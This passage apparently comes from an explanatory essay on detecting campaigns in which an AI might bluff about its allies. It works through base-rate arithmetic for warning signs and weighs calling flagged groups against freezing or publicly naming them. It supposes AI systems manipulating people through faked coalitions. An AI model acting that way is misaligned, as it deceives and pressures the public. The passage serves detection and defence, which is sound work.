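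Even 1 in 100 is probably much too high, since nobody has yet documented an AI attempting the whole bluff. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 1,000 campaigns with the sign would be bluffs.

A sign that rarely appears in honest campaigns is far more useful. Suppose that in 80 per cent of bluffs, but only 1 in 200 other campaigns, several named allies publicly deny being involved. If 1 campaign in 100 is a bluff, as before, a campaign with those denials would be a bluff about 62 per cent of the time. Finding several common signs together helps less than it seems to, because a pushy sales team is likely to set deadlines and talk about inevitability in the same letter.

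If an office found 107 suspicious campaigns and only 8 were bluffs, it could reasonably telephone all 107, but freezing their bank accounts would harm 99 innocent groups. Such mistakes may not fall evenly, since false alarms in the Telegram study were more common for some political perspectives than for others. Publishing the list before making the calls would also be risky, because Schroeder and colleagues warn that manipulators can discredit real people by accusing them of being bots.
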